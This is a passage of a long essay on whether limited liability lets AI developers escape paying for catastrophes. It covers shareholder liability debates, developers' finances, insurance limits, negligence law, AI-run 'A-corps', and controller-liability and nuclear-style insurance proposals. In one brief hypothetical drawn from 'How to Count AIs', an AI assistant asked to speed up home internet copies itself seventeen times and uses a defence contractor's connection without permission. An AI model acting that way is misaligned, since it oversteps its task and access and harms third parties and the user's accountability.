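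The comparison with customers and lenders is also imperfect, because a lender gets fixed interest and a customer gets the goods, while shareholders get everything left over, with no upper limit. A reader who replied to Kinsella online argued that someone who owns 1% of a company and gets 1% of its profits should also bear 1% of its liabilities, and called limited liability free insurance for owners. Some scholars accept the conclusion that Kinsella finds absurd. Simkovic, as Verstein notes, would extend unlimited liability to a firm's lenders as well as its shareholders.

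Hansmann and Kraakman answer the lack-of-control argument by saying that it would excuse the company as well as its owners. This answer has less force against Kinsella than against most people, because he doubts, in *Corporations and Limited Liability for Torts* (2008), that even employers should pay for wrongs they did not direct. His position is consistent, but it would leave most people injured by a company's employees with a claim only against the employee, whose savings may be small.

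### Libertarians against one another

Rothbard took both sides of this question. In the main text of *Power and Market*, he defends limited liability as a matter of free contract, but in a footnote he calls limited liability for torts "the illegitimate conferring of a special privilege". In a later essay, which Kinsella (2010) quotes in *Rothbard on Corporations and Limited Liability for Tort*, Rothbard wrote that if a manager injures someone, there is "no reason but 'deep pockets'" to make innocent stockholders pay. The footnote does not distinguish owners who run their companies from other stockholders, though that distinction could reconcile the two passages. It is more likely that Rothbard changed his mind or never thought the question through.

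Hessen, often cited as a defender of companies, condemned limited liability for some of their owners. He argued that whoever controls a business should pay for its employees' torts, whatever its legal form. He therefore called the one-man corporation an injustice, since a sole trader can form one, give it little money and insurance, and leave accident victims with nothing. The legal scholar Henry Manne, reviewing Hessen's book in 1979, thought this conceded too much. He wrote that Hessen had "taken the whole matter too seriously", since limited liability in tort had little economic effect and any alternative would be complicated to run.

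Hessen's principle would also be harsher on hired managers than present law is. The head of a delivery company with 100,000 employees would owe damages for a crash involving a company driver he or she had never met. If *respondeat superior* is justified by personal choice and supervision, that justification hardly fits the executive better than it fits a shareholder.

Rothbard, Hessen, Manne and Kinsella agree that the question matters little for large companies, whose assets and insurance normally cover their accidents. Kinsella adds that if shareholders were liable, a company could cheaply extend the insurance it already buys for its directors. That is plausible for a delivery van crash, but for the $10 billion firm facing a $50 billion disaster, the extra cover would cost at least $40 million a year, if any insurer would sell that much. And if such cover were cheap, shareholders would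 lose little by having to buy it.

### A subsidy compared with what?

Millon argues that limited liability is best understood as a subsidy to encourage investment, paid for by the company's creditors. These include tort victims, who bear whatever the company cannot pay. Millon does not want to abolish the subsidy, because governments subsidise many useful things and investors who run a business responsibly may deserve protection from bad luck. Under Millon's proposal, owners would lose their protection if they controlled a dangerous business and failed to provide a reasonable amount of insurance or cash for the people it might injure. They would keep it if they had bought sensible cover and an accident was worse than anyone could reasonably have planned for.

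The legal scholar Katharina Pistor is much more hostile to limited liability. In *Limited liability is causing unlimited harm*, Pistor (2020) calls it a "hefty legal subsidy" that gives investors "a license to harm". She argues that property is supposed to make owners bear the costs of what they own, while limited liability lets shareholders profit from damage without paying for it.

"License" is the wrong word if taken literally, because a licence makes lawful something that would otherwise be a wrong, such as walking across another person's land. Limited liability does not make any accident lawful. It limits how much the owners can lose, but the company and any individual who was at fault still owe full damages.

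Boeing is one of Pistor's weaker examples, because the company was solvent and limited liability does not explain why it didn't pay victims' families far more. The families of the 346 people who died in two crashes had a disaster fund of $50 million, or about $144,500 for each victim, while shareholders received $43 billion through share repurchases between 2013 and 2019. Purdue Pharma, the bankrupt maker of the opioid OxyContin, is a better example. Verstein reports that it had distributed $11 billion to its owners, who would have given up about $6 billion under a reorganisation plan that was before the Supreme Court when he wrote.

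Whether owners receive a subsidy depends on which rule we compare the present law with. The $10 billion firm discussed earlier has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $50 billion of harm. Suppose its shareholders could together pay the $40 billion the firm could not, and the few who run the firm have $1 billion outside it.

| Rule used for comparison | Who would pay after the disaster | Average effect of present law on shareholders |
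|---|---|---|
| All shareholders owe the excess harm | The firm $10 billion, its shareholders $40 billion | They gain $40 million a year |
| Only those who control the firm owe the excess harm | The firm $10 billion, its controllers $1 billion | Controllers gain $1 million a year, passive shareholders nothing |
| Nobody pays for another person's wrong | The individuals at fault, as far as they can | They lose $10 million a year |

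The law gives these shareholders $40 million a year by Pistor's standard, but takes $10 million from them by the standard Kinsella leans towards, because an accident they did not cause can wipe out their investment.

History does not settle which comparison is right. Verstein explains that where shareholders once had to pay their companies' debts, the theory was that they were like partners. *Watered Stock Commissions Blue Sky Laws Stock without Par Value*, an old law review article, calls stockholders' exemption "a modern invention" and reports that Massachusetts did not grant it until 1830. That makes limited liability look like a departure from an older rule. But Hessen traced the older rule to medieval Italy, where partners were usually relatives who mixed family and business money, and family honour required them to pay. That origin is no special reason to treat the rule as the natural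 one for investors who have never met.

Economists who want each activity to bear its full cost have a reason to choose the first row, and people who think that only fault or control creates responsibility have a reason to choose one of the others. They disagree about what people owe one another, so measuring the money more accurately would not settle the matter. The disagreement does not affect premise 3, because the firm has the same weak incentive to prevent the disaster whether we describe its owners as subsidised or as never having owed the debt.

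Kinsella objects that companies pay for any benefit they get, through corporate income tax and costly regulation. Even if they pay a lot, the tax goes to the government rather than to victims, and a dangerous company pays no more tax than a safe one with the same profit. American limited liability companies can also choose to have their profits taxed only as their owners' income, without the owners losing any protection.

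### Six people who do not pay, or do

A bank that lends $1 billion to a dangerous firm can lose only its loan. This protection doesn't come from company statutes, since the bank also has it when it lends to a sole trader. Keeler (1977), in *Money*, a column for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that a liable shareholder would be the only passive investor who had to pay a firm's debts, and likened this to making depositors pay their bank's debts. The comparison is fair for shareholders who only supply money, but misleading for those who direct the firm.

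An index-fund investor whose pension fund has put $10 of their savings into the $10 billion firm would owe $40 after the disaster under pro rata liability. At a 0.1% yearly risk, the immunity is worth four cents a year to them. This investor has probably never heard of the firm, and the fund casts the votes. Calling the protection a privilege therefore assumes that a share of the profits is enough to make someone responsible. The small sum doesn't settle whether it is a privilege, because a billion holdings of $10 add up to the whole firm and the victims are still $40 billion short.

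**A partner in an unincorporated firm.** An ordinary partner can be liable for the whole of a claim that the partnership cannot pay. In a firm with 300 partners, a partner in London can be liable for a loss in Leeds caused by a clerk she had no part in hiring. This is the best evidence that the law sometimes holds people liable for sharing in a business they do not personally supervise. Hessen thought that each partner should owe only a share of accidental harm, and warned that the present rule drives wealthy partners to form companies. Legislatures have since created limited liability partnerships, so partners with unlimited liability are increasingly an exception.

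A driver with few possessions injures a cyclist, owes $2 million and files for bankruptcy. American law will usually cancel what the driver cannot pay, unless the injury was wilful and malicious or the driver was drunk. This relief is at least as much a privilege as limited liability in every sense of the word, because the law creates it, the cyclist bears its cost, and it departs from the usual rule that people must pay their debts. Anyone who objects to limited liability because it leaves victims unpaid has to explain why bankruptcy is acceptable.

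The best explanation is that limited liability, unlike bankruptcy, protects even people who could pay. In bankruptcy, the driver must give up everything except what the law exempts, such as basic household goods and, in some states, a valuable home. A shareholder with $5 million in other investments keeps all of it. Without bankruptcy, the driver might work for decades with no hope of clearing the debt, and the cyclist would recover little more. The difference shrinks when the shareholder has no other wealth, since bankruptcy would then protect them almost as well.

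Suppose a woman owns a $600,000 house and runs an uninsured courier business worth $50,000. Her driver negligently does $500,000 of harm. If she trades in her own name, she is liable for all of it under *respondeat superior*. If she trades through a company of which she is the sole shareholder, the victim gets only the company's $50,000. She hired the same driver and gave the same instructions in both cases, so the victim gets $450,000 less solely because she registered a company.

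The courier remains liable for her own carelessness, such as hiring a driver she knew to be dangerous. Bainbridge (2005), in *Abolishing LLC Veil Piercing*, argues that courts should ask only whether an owner did something that makes them directly liable. That test would hold owners liable for the worst conduct. But it would still spare the courier from paying for harm caused by a driver she chose with reasonable care, while a competitor who has not formed a company would have to pay. Her protection therefore meets Hessen's own definition of a special privilege, which was a feature that other kinds of business lack and cannot obtain by contract.

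A large company might move a dangerous plant into a subsidiary, appoint the subsidiary's directors, and leave it with little money or insurance. If the plant were a department of the parent, victims could collect from everything the parent owns. The arguments that defend passive shareholders do not protect this parent. Kinsella's argument covers only a shareholder who "does not manage the affairs of the firm", Hessen would hold liable whoever is in control, and Schley would hold liable a shareholder who carelessly underfunded the firm. A parent that directs the plant and drains its profits therefore has almost no defence, though it would have a better one if it funded the subsidiary properly and left it alone.

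Unlike the courier, such a parent company may be able to pay for very large accidents, so its immunity can cost victims billions. The argument that limited liability is a privilege is therefore strongest against owners who control a dangerous business and have wealth outside it. For them, premise 2 is secure on nearly every view of who should answer for a company's torts. Extending the argument to index-fund investors requires the further claim that people who profit from a company without controlling it have a duty to pay for its torts.

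## Whether AI developers could pay for a catastrophe

Premise 4 of the argument is that AI developers could cause more harm than they could pay for. This was easier to believe when most leading AI companies were small start-ups. By late 2026 they were among the most valuable companies in the world, and the richest could pay for a very large industrial disaster.

The five developers that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and xAI has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Limited liability still protects their shareholders, as it does the owners of the other three developers.

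### What the developers have

In November 2026, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In 2025, it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI's Next Round*). Until it lists, OpenAI does not have to publish full accounts, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much cash it has.

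Anthropic has had to disclose more because it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. In *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss was an accounting effect, which arose because investors held notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value with the shares. The company's cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

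Alphabet and Meta have long been rich. Trout found in mid-2025 that each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. So did Microsoft and Amazon, which own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. xAI, then a separate company, was valued at $80 billion but had revenue of only about $100 million a year. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* that xAI's new parent, SpaceX, has since had a "record trading debut".

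### Why a valuation is not a fund for victims

OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. Investors put in $11 billion at that price, which is less than 1% of the valuation. Most of the rest reflects profits that people expect OpenAI to earn in the future, which it cannot use to pay victims today.

After a disaster, an AI developer might never earn the profits its investors expect. BP's shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, although most of its oilfields and refineries were still working. BP could sell some of these to raise money, but Trout points out that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly algorithms, brands and expertise, which are hard to sell once a firm has defaulted. Employees can also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce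 non-compete agreements. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft when the board tried to remove Altman.

A developer that needed cash after a disaster might struggle to sell its technology to a rival, because the disaster might reduce the value of other developers too. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage its business.

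Cash is a more reliable source of compensation than a company's valuation, but victims may have to share it with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the money it has on hand. If Anthropic went bankrupt and stopped buying, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, normally as unsecured creditors ranking equally with tort victims. If it owed victims and suppliers $200 billion each and had $131 billion to divide, victims would recover about 33 cents on the dollar, compared with about 66 cents if there were no other claims.

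A high valuation can still help victims if enough of it survives the disaster, because investors would rather pay a $20 billion bill than lose a company still worth $600 billion. Trout thinks OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise money this way, but warns that investors could panic and sell, pushing either company into bankruptcy. BP survived the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It estimated the total cost at about $65 billion and paid over many years by selling assets and using its profits.

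### From a billion dollars to trillions

Legislators have set the threshold for an AI catastrophe far below what BP paid. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the wording mirrors California's AI laws. Any of the five developers could pay $1 billion in damages, so limited liability would not reduce what victims of a $1 billion catastrophe receive. But the damage could exceed these thresholds, and money cannot make up for deaths.

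A disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon would cost 65 times as much. Alphabet and Meta could pay for it. Anthropic could too, if other creditors did not take too much of its cash. OpenAI's position is less clear, because its valuation is weak evidence of what it could pay at short notice.

Limited liability matters most when a disaster would ruin the developer but not its owners. Suppose a developer with $100 billion does $300 billion of harm, and a company as rich as Microsoft owns a fifth of the developer. Under limited liability, this shareholder would owe none of the remaining $200 billion. Under pro rata liability, it would owe a fifth of that, or $40 billion, which it could afford to pay.

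xAI's position in 2025 was similar, except that the rich owner was a person. Trout thought that xAI was less likely to be judgment-proof than other start-ups because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, was backing it. Musk could have chosen to rescue the company, but victims could not normally have forced him to. If xAI is now a separate subsidiary, its victims would face the same problem with SpaceX.

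A pandemic would cost far more than any AI developer could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, roughly half of it in lost lives and health. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan accepts that the worst AI disasters could bankrupt even the richest developers. Shareholders could not make up the difference, because a pandemic would also damage most of their other investments. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that some AI catastrophes would be too large for any single country to remedy.

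The table applies the three ranges of harm to these cases, assuming that a court holds the developer liable for everything.

| Harm | Could Alphabet or Meta pay? | Could OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI pay? | What limited liability changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the threshold in the draft bill | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| $65 billion, the cost of Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Perhaps | It causes any shortfall that the owners could have covered |
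| $300 billion | Perhaps | Probably not | It may cause most or all of the shortfall |
| $16 trillion, the estimate for Covid-19 | No | No | It causes only the small part that the owners could have paid |

Developers therefore have a good answer to premise 4 for most harms that have a precedent in industry. Trout tested whether they could pay $20 billion and found it very implausible that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon would be unable to. Trout was less sure about the start-ups, including Anthropic, but Anthropic's reported cash is now more than six times that amount.

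Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main reason developers take too little care. Trout does not think Altman or Musk would behave very differently if the law required OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. The race for market share and overconfidence among founders may matter more.

But Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. It is not an estimate of the harm AI could do. A company that can pay $20 billion may be unable to pay $1 trillion, and premise 4 requires only that harms of that size are possible.

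### What insurers cover

According to Trout, the largest property and casualty policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, each provide a few billion dollars of cover. A company with several might have up to $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to back all their other policies, including those for hurricanes and house fires.

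Developers seem to have much less insurance than the market could supply. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft bill.

Insurance brokers generally expect ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot giving false information. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers could argue that AI accidents are not covered, though courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by writing explicit exclusions. Trout cites new exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. In November 2025, the *Financial Times*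 reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion.

Ordinary policies would not cover most catastrophes, even without an AI exclusion. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A state-backed cyberattack on a power grid could fall under two of these exclusions. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue. If the limit is $5 million and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

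No commercial insurer could cover human extinction. Trout thinks a specialised insurer could cover catastrophes that don't threaten human survival, but doubts that one will appear unless the law requires developers to buy such cover.

Anthropic has warned investors about this gap in its IPO filing, which says that catastrophic losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote so much about risks to investors and so little about risks to everyone else. That imbalance is to be expected, since the filing is meant to inform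 people who might buy shares. Unlike investors, involuntary creditors could not set terms to match the risk even if they read the filing.

### When the developer owes nothing

Victims of a disaster may also go unpaid even if the developer could easily afford to compensate them, because the developer may not be legally liable. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under present American law. A negligence claim fails unless the victim shows that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

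Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and damage to property. It allows claims for purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If a negligently built AI sales agent defrauded a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim against the developer. Similarly, if a cyberattack stopped thousands of businesses from trading, they could lose billions of dollars and be unable to recover the money from anyone except the attacker. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

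Breach is hard to prove if the developer was careful and the model still did something nobody had foreseen. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks such cases are probably rare, because courts can usually trace the harm to a failure in design, testing or supervision. He considers existing law largely sufficient. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would excuse a developer for releasing a dangerous model just because its behaviour was hard to predict. Under the article's proposal, a glaring malfunction would by itself be enough evidence of negligence to send the case to a jury.

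To prove causation, the victim has to connect the injury to the particular thing the developer did wrong. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps by delaying the release. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when the negligence is clear.

But a victim may not be able to show which model an attacker used. This is especially hard when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then run a copy without the developer keeping a record. So a riskier way of releasing a model can make its developer harder to sue. Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating dangers, since their findings may become evidence against them. This is one reason the article calls for safety regulation as well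 as liability.

Courts also hesitate to hold a company liable for someone else's crime. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal from a digital wallet. If developers had to pay for every such theft, they might stop offering useful lessons. But Ramakrishnan argues that developers should sometimes have to pay for misuse, and that more dangerous capabilities need more caution and a stronger justification.

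In all these cases the company owes nothing, so abolishing limited liability would not help the victims. That would be true even if a terrorist used a model to start a pandemic, provided a court found that the developer had taken reasonable care.

### What a negligence rule can do for a firm that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence can make a firm that might go bankrupt more careful, a reason Shavell's model also supports. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns, calculated from the example's figures, add the cost of each programme to the average loss that remains.

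| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the firm under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the firm would choose the basic one. A negligence rule would do better if courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the firm could then spend $50 million and owe nothing after an accident, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic programme.

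On these figures, a negligence rule would not give the firm enough incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although Ramakrishnan argues that the incentive would be significant. If courts required that programme, complying would cost $200 million, while keeping the basic programme and risking bankruptcy would still cost only $60 million on average. Complying would be the cheapest option only if the firm had more than $30 billion in assets. A company that stood to lose Anthropic's reported $131 billion would choose the comprehensive programme under either rule, so a rich developer does have a strong financial reason to prevent a catastrophe of this size.

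### Small firms with powerful models

The firm that uses a model may be much poorer than the one that built it. Tran describes a South-East Asian company building a medical chatbot on a model that an American developer, such as Meta, has released for anyone to use. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company may be liable, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer would be. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer should usually not have to pay when a customer, such as a university, negligently modifies its model, unless the developer had reason to expect this.

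Suppose the chatbot company has $2 million and causes $100 million of harm. If only that company is liable, its patients will be $98 million short, however much the model's developer is worth. How much of that shortfall is due to limited liability depends, as before, on the owners' other wealth. Premise 4 is therefore true of small deployers at levels of harm that Alphabet or Meta could easily pay for.

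Victims outside the developer's country face further obstacles. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. Tran uses the case to show that it can be hard to decide which country's courts should hear even one person's claim, and which country's laws apply.

### Companies run by AI systems

The company that owes the damages might one day have no human managers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein, and Salib propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own but AI systems would run. It is meant to address a problem of identification. AI agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear, so victims may not know which agent harmed them or who was responsible for it. In the opening scenario, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen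 copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection.

An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. AI systems would need its secure digital certificate to act on its behalf, and the law would treat anything they did with the certificate as the A-corp's own act. The law would also require the A-corp to disclose its human owners, so victims could find out whom to sue.

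Arbel and colleagues would give these owners limited liability. They argue that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented would not deter anything, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps instead of untraceable agents. Owners would still lose their stake, and existing rules would often make them liable for harm they could have prevented. Arbel and colleagues are open to wider veil piercing, or even unlimited liability, if experience shows that owners need more incentive.

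The first reason leaves out some of the choices owners have. Even if they cannot control what an AI agent does, they can decide whether to use it, what work to give it and how much money or insurance to put behind it. Making them liable would affect all these decisions.

The proposal also assumes that the threat of losing the A-corp's assets would discipline the AI systems, which would need those assets to pursue their goals. But Shavell's reasoning applies to AI managers as well as human ones, so an A-corp with only $50,000 would have little reason to be careful. Unless the law required a minimum amount of capital or insurance, an owner could divide risky work among a hundred such companies, as the New York taxi owners did with their cabs.

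## Other ways to make those who create the risk carry the loss

The law could make whoever controls a company pay any damages the company can't cover. An owner would then gain nothing by splitting risky work among a hundred companies with almost no assets. In *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Mendelson (2002) proposed this rule for corporations in general. Ordinary investors would not be liable under it, whereas Hansmann and Kraakman's plan would make every shareholder pay. Other schemes would exempt all owners and instead charge the state that chartered the company, an insurer or the company's competitors.

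### Controller liability

Mendelson's rule applies to any shareholder with the "capacity to control" a company through ownership. A parent that owns most of a subsidiary has this capacity even if it stays out of the subsidiary's affairs. Somebody with two hundred General Motors shares does not, and neither does a pension fund that holds 8% of a company and once casts the deciding votes for a director. Courts would have to decide the cases in between on their facts. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, presumes control when one holder has more than 25% of the votes. The federal securities regulator has noted that many people believe 20% is usually enough when the other shares are spread among many holders.

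A controller would owe all of the excess harm, however small its stake. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion does $300 billion of harm, and a company as rich as Microsoft owns a fifth of the developer. Under pro rata liability, this shareholder would owe $40 billion. Under Mendelson's rule, it would owe the whole $200 billion if its stake gave it control, and nothing otherwise. Investors with stakes near the threshold for control would have a strong reason to sell a few shares.

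Mendelson would make controlling shareholders pay in full because they get more out of a company than their shares alone would give them, for example through tax advantages or business for their other firms. Buyers often pay 30–40% or more above the market price for a controlling stake. If controlling shareholders received this extra benefit but owed only a proportional share of the damage, some harmful projects would still be profitable for them. They can also push cautious managers into taking risks. And a victim can sue one controlling shareholder much more cheaply than thousands of small ones.

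In one of Mendelson's cases, a subsidiary of the chemical company Velsicol ran a mercury plant in New Jersey. The plant left higher concentrations of mercury in nearby sediment than anyone had found in fresh water anywhere. Seven years after the subsidiary was founded, it gave Velsicol 33 of its 40 acres as a dividend. Velsicol's officers filled the subsidiary's board and oversaw its daily work, yet the state's highest court refused to pierce the veil. Velsicol eventually had to clean up, but only because a state environmental statute applied to it. Controller liability would have given the same result without a special statute.

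Mendelson's other main case is less clear. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of Dow Corning, which went bankrupt in 1995 facing claims over silicone breast implants. Courts would not pierce the veil, although Dow Chemical alone was worth $8–9 billion. But Dow Chemical contributed to a $2.35 billion fund for claimants in return for protection from further lawsuits, and Mendelson accepts that the victims might not have received more under the new rule.

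The main objection is that controlling shareholders would become too cautious. Suppose a parent owns 60% of a company and control is worth another 10% to it. The parent would get about 70% of the gains from a new project but owe 100% of any harm the company can't pay for, so it might reject a project that would do more good than harm. Mendelson replies that the parent can avoid this by having the company buy enough insurance, because all the shareholders then share the premium. This works for ordinary accidents but not for AI catastrophes that insurers exclude, although people worried about those may not mind if developers are somewhat too careful.

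The rule also does nothing when a company has no controller. Meta has one, since Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, but a developer with many medium-sized investors might not. Mendelson expects managers to be more careful when no dominant owner is pressing them for profit. Glynn, in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, would fill the gap by making top officers liable for their company's torts, since they make the decisions. But even a very rich executive could cover little of a $200 billion shortfall.

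One moral argument also favors holding controlling shareholders liable rather than all shareholders. *Does Control Make a Difference?* concludes that ethics supports making some shareholders compensate a company's victims, and that what they owe depends partly on how much control they had. It finds no moral basis for charging all shareholders pro rata.

LoPucki has turned Mendelson's idea into a proposed federal statute. It would impose liability on people who actually controlled the company, whether or not they owned shares. An owner who could have controlled the company but left it alone might therefore escape liability. What matters is who was in control when the company did wrong, even if the harm came later. If a developer skipped its safety tests in 2027, changed hands in 2028 and caused a disaster in 2029, the seller would pay. This would stop owners from escaping liability by passing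 a dangerous business to someone poor just before an accident.

LoPucki would use access to the American market to address Grundfest's worry about foreign shareholders. The real owners of any company doing business in the United States would have to accept the authority of American courts, wherever they live and however many companies stand in between. Anyone who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business there, and the government would impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that protected such people. The threat is serious for a developer that needs American customers, but weak against a foreign laboratory that gives its model away or an owner already ruined by the disaster.

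LoPucki's warning about AI companies with almost no money does not apply to the leading developers, but it would apply if a rich developer moved a hazardous project into a subsidiary with almost no assets. Controller liability would handle that case well. It would help less if the harm exceeded what the controller could pay, because it only adds the controller's assets to what victims can claim.

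### The state that granted the charter

Verstein would keep limited liability for shareholders but make the government that grants it cover the unpaid losses. If a Delaware corporation could not pay the people it had injured, the State of Delaware would. Delaware's taxpayers did not cause the harm, but Verstein considers the arrangement fair because the state profits from selling charters whose terms leave victims without full compensation.

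The owners would have no more at stake than they do now, so they would not take more care of their own accord. Verstein concedes this and relies on the state to change their behaviour. A state that had to pay for the damage could charge dangerous companies more, make them buy insurance or demand a yearly audit of their risks. Space law provides a precedent, because a country must pay if a satellite it launched falls on someone's house, even if a private company owned the satellite.

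Verstein calculates that a $1 billion debt would cost Delaware about $1,000 per resident, half of what each resident gained from the state's charter business in 2022. Delaware could bear that, but a $200 billion shortfall would cost nearly $200,000 per resident and use up a century of charter income. The scheme suits businesses like petrol stations and taxi fleets, but a state would probably not charter a frontier AI developer on these terms unless it could also inspect the developer's safety work, which would make the state a safety regulator.

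### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear bargain

A legislature could also require dangerous companies to insure themselves directly, as Texas did with its oil producers. Hansmann and Kraakman accepted this remedy for some industries, but not as a general replacement for owners' liability. But somebody in government has to choose the amount of cover, and Kraakman pointed out in 1984 that managers usually know more than legislators about the risks their firms run. Mendelson makes the same objection. If the required cover is too small, victims still go unpaid, and if it is too large, useful firms close. Under unlimited liability, nobody has to set the amount in advance, because the owners owe whatever the harm turns out to be.

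Insurers also need risks that do not all come true at once. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, that would make manufacturers and deployers pay for every physical injury arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. This works for driverless cars because crashes are mostly independent. Logue rejects the same rule for AI financial advice, where a market fall would hurt most customers at once. An AI disaster that injured millions of people in one week would be hard to insure for the same reason.

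The Price-Anderson Act has governed how the American nuclear industry pays for accidents since 1957. Under the amounts set in 2023 and 2024, the operator of each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could total roughly $15 billion, so victims of one accident could draw on about $15.5 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether taxpayers should pay any of the rest. In 2024, Congress extended the Act for another forty years.

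Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar bargain for AI. It would cover "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be:

- strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness
- exclusive, so they could not sue chipmakers, cloud providers or the hospital that used the model
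- capped, with compulsory insurance.

Exclusive liability means only one party needs insurance for a given disaster. Insurers would have few past accidents to learn from, so Trout expects they would need to inspect developers and study how a disaster might happen. They would probably also have to pool their money, so that no single insurer had to pay for research that helped them all. Nuclear insurers already send specialist engineers into plants. The nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility's top two executives had ignored warnings, which led to their dismissal.

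Compulsory insurance could also correct what economists call a winner's curse. If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the company that rushes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that charges for the risk in advance makes this company pay even though its managers don't believe in the risk.

But a cap is a second limit on liability. Limited liability already protects the owners from claims the company cannot pay, and a cap would also protect the company from some it could pay. Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, and that victims would be better off with a legal cap well above what the developer could have paid, as long as insurance covered liability up to that cap. Trout adds that without a cap, premiums would be too high for anyone to afford, and that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers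 to scale back their work rather than take more care.

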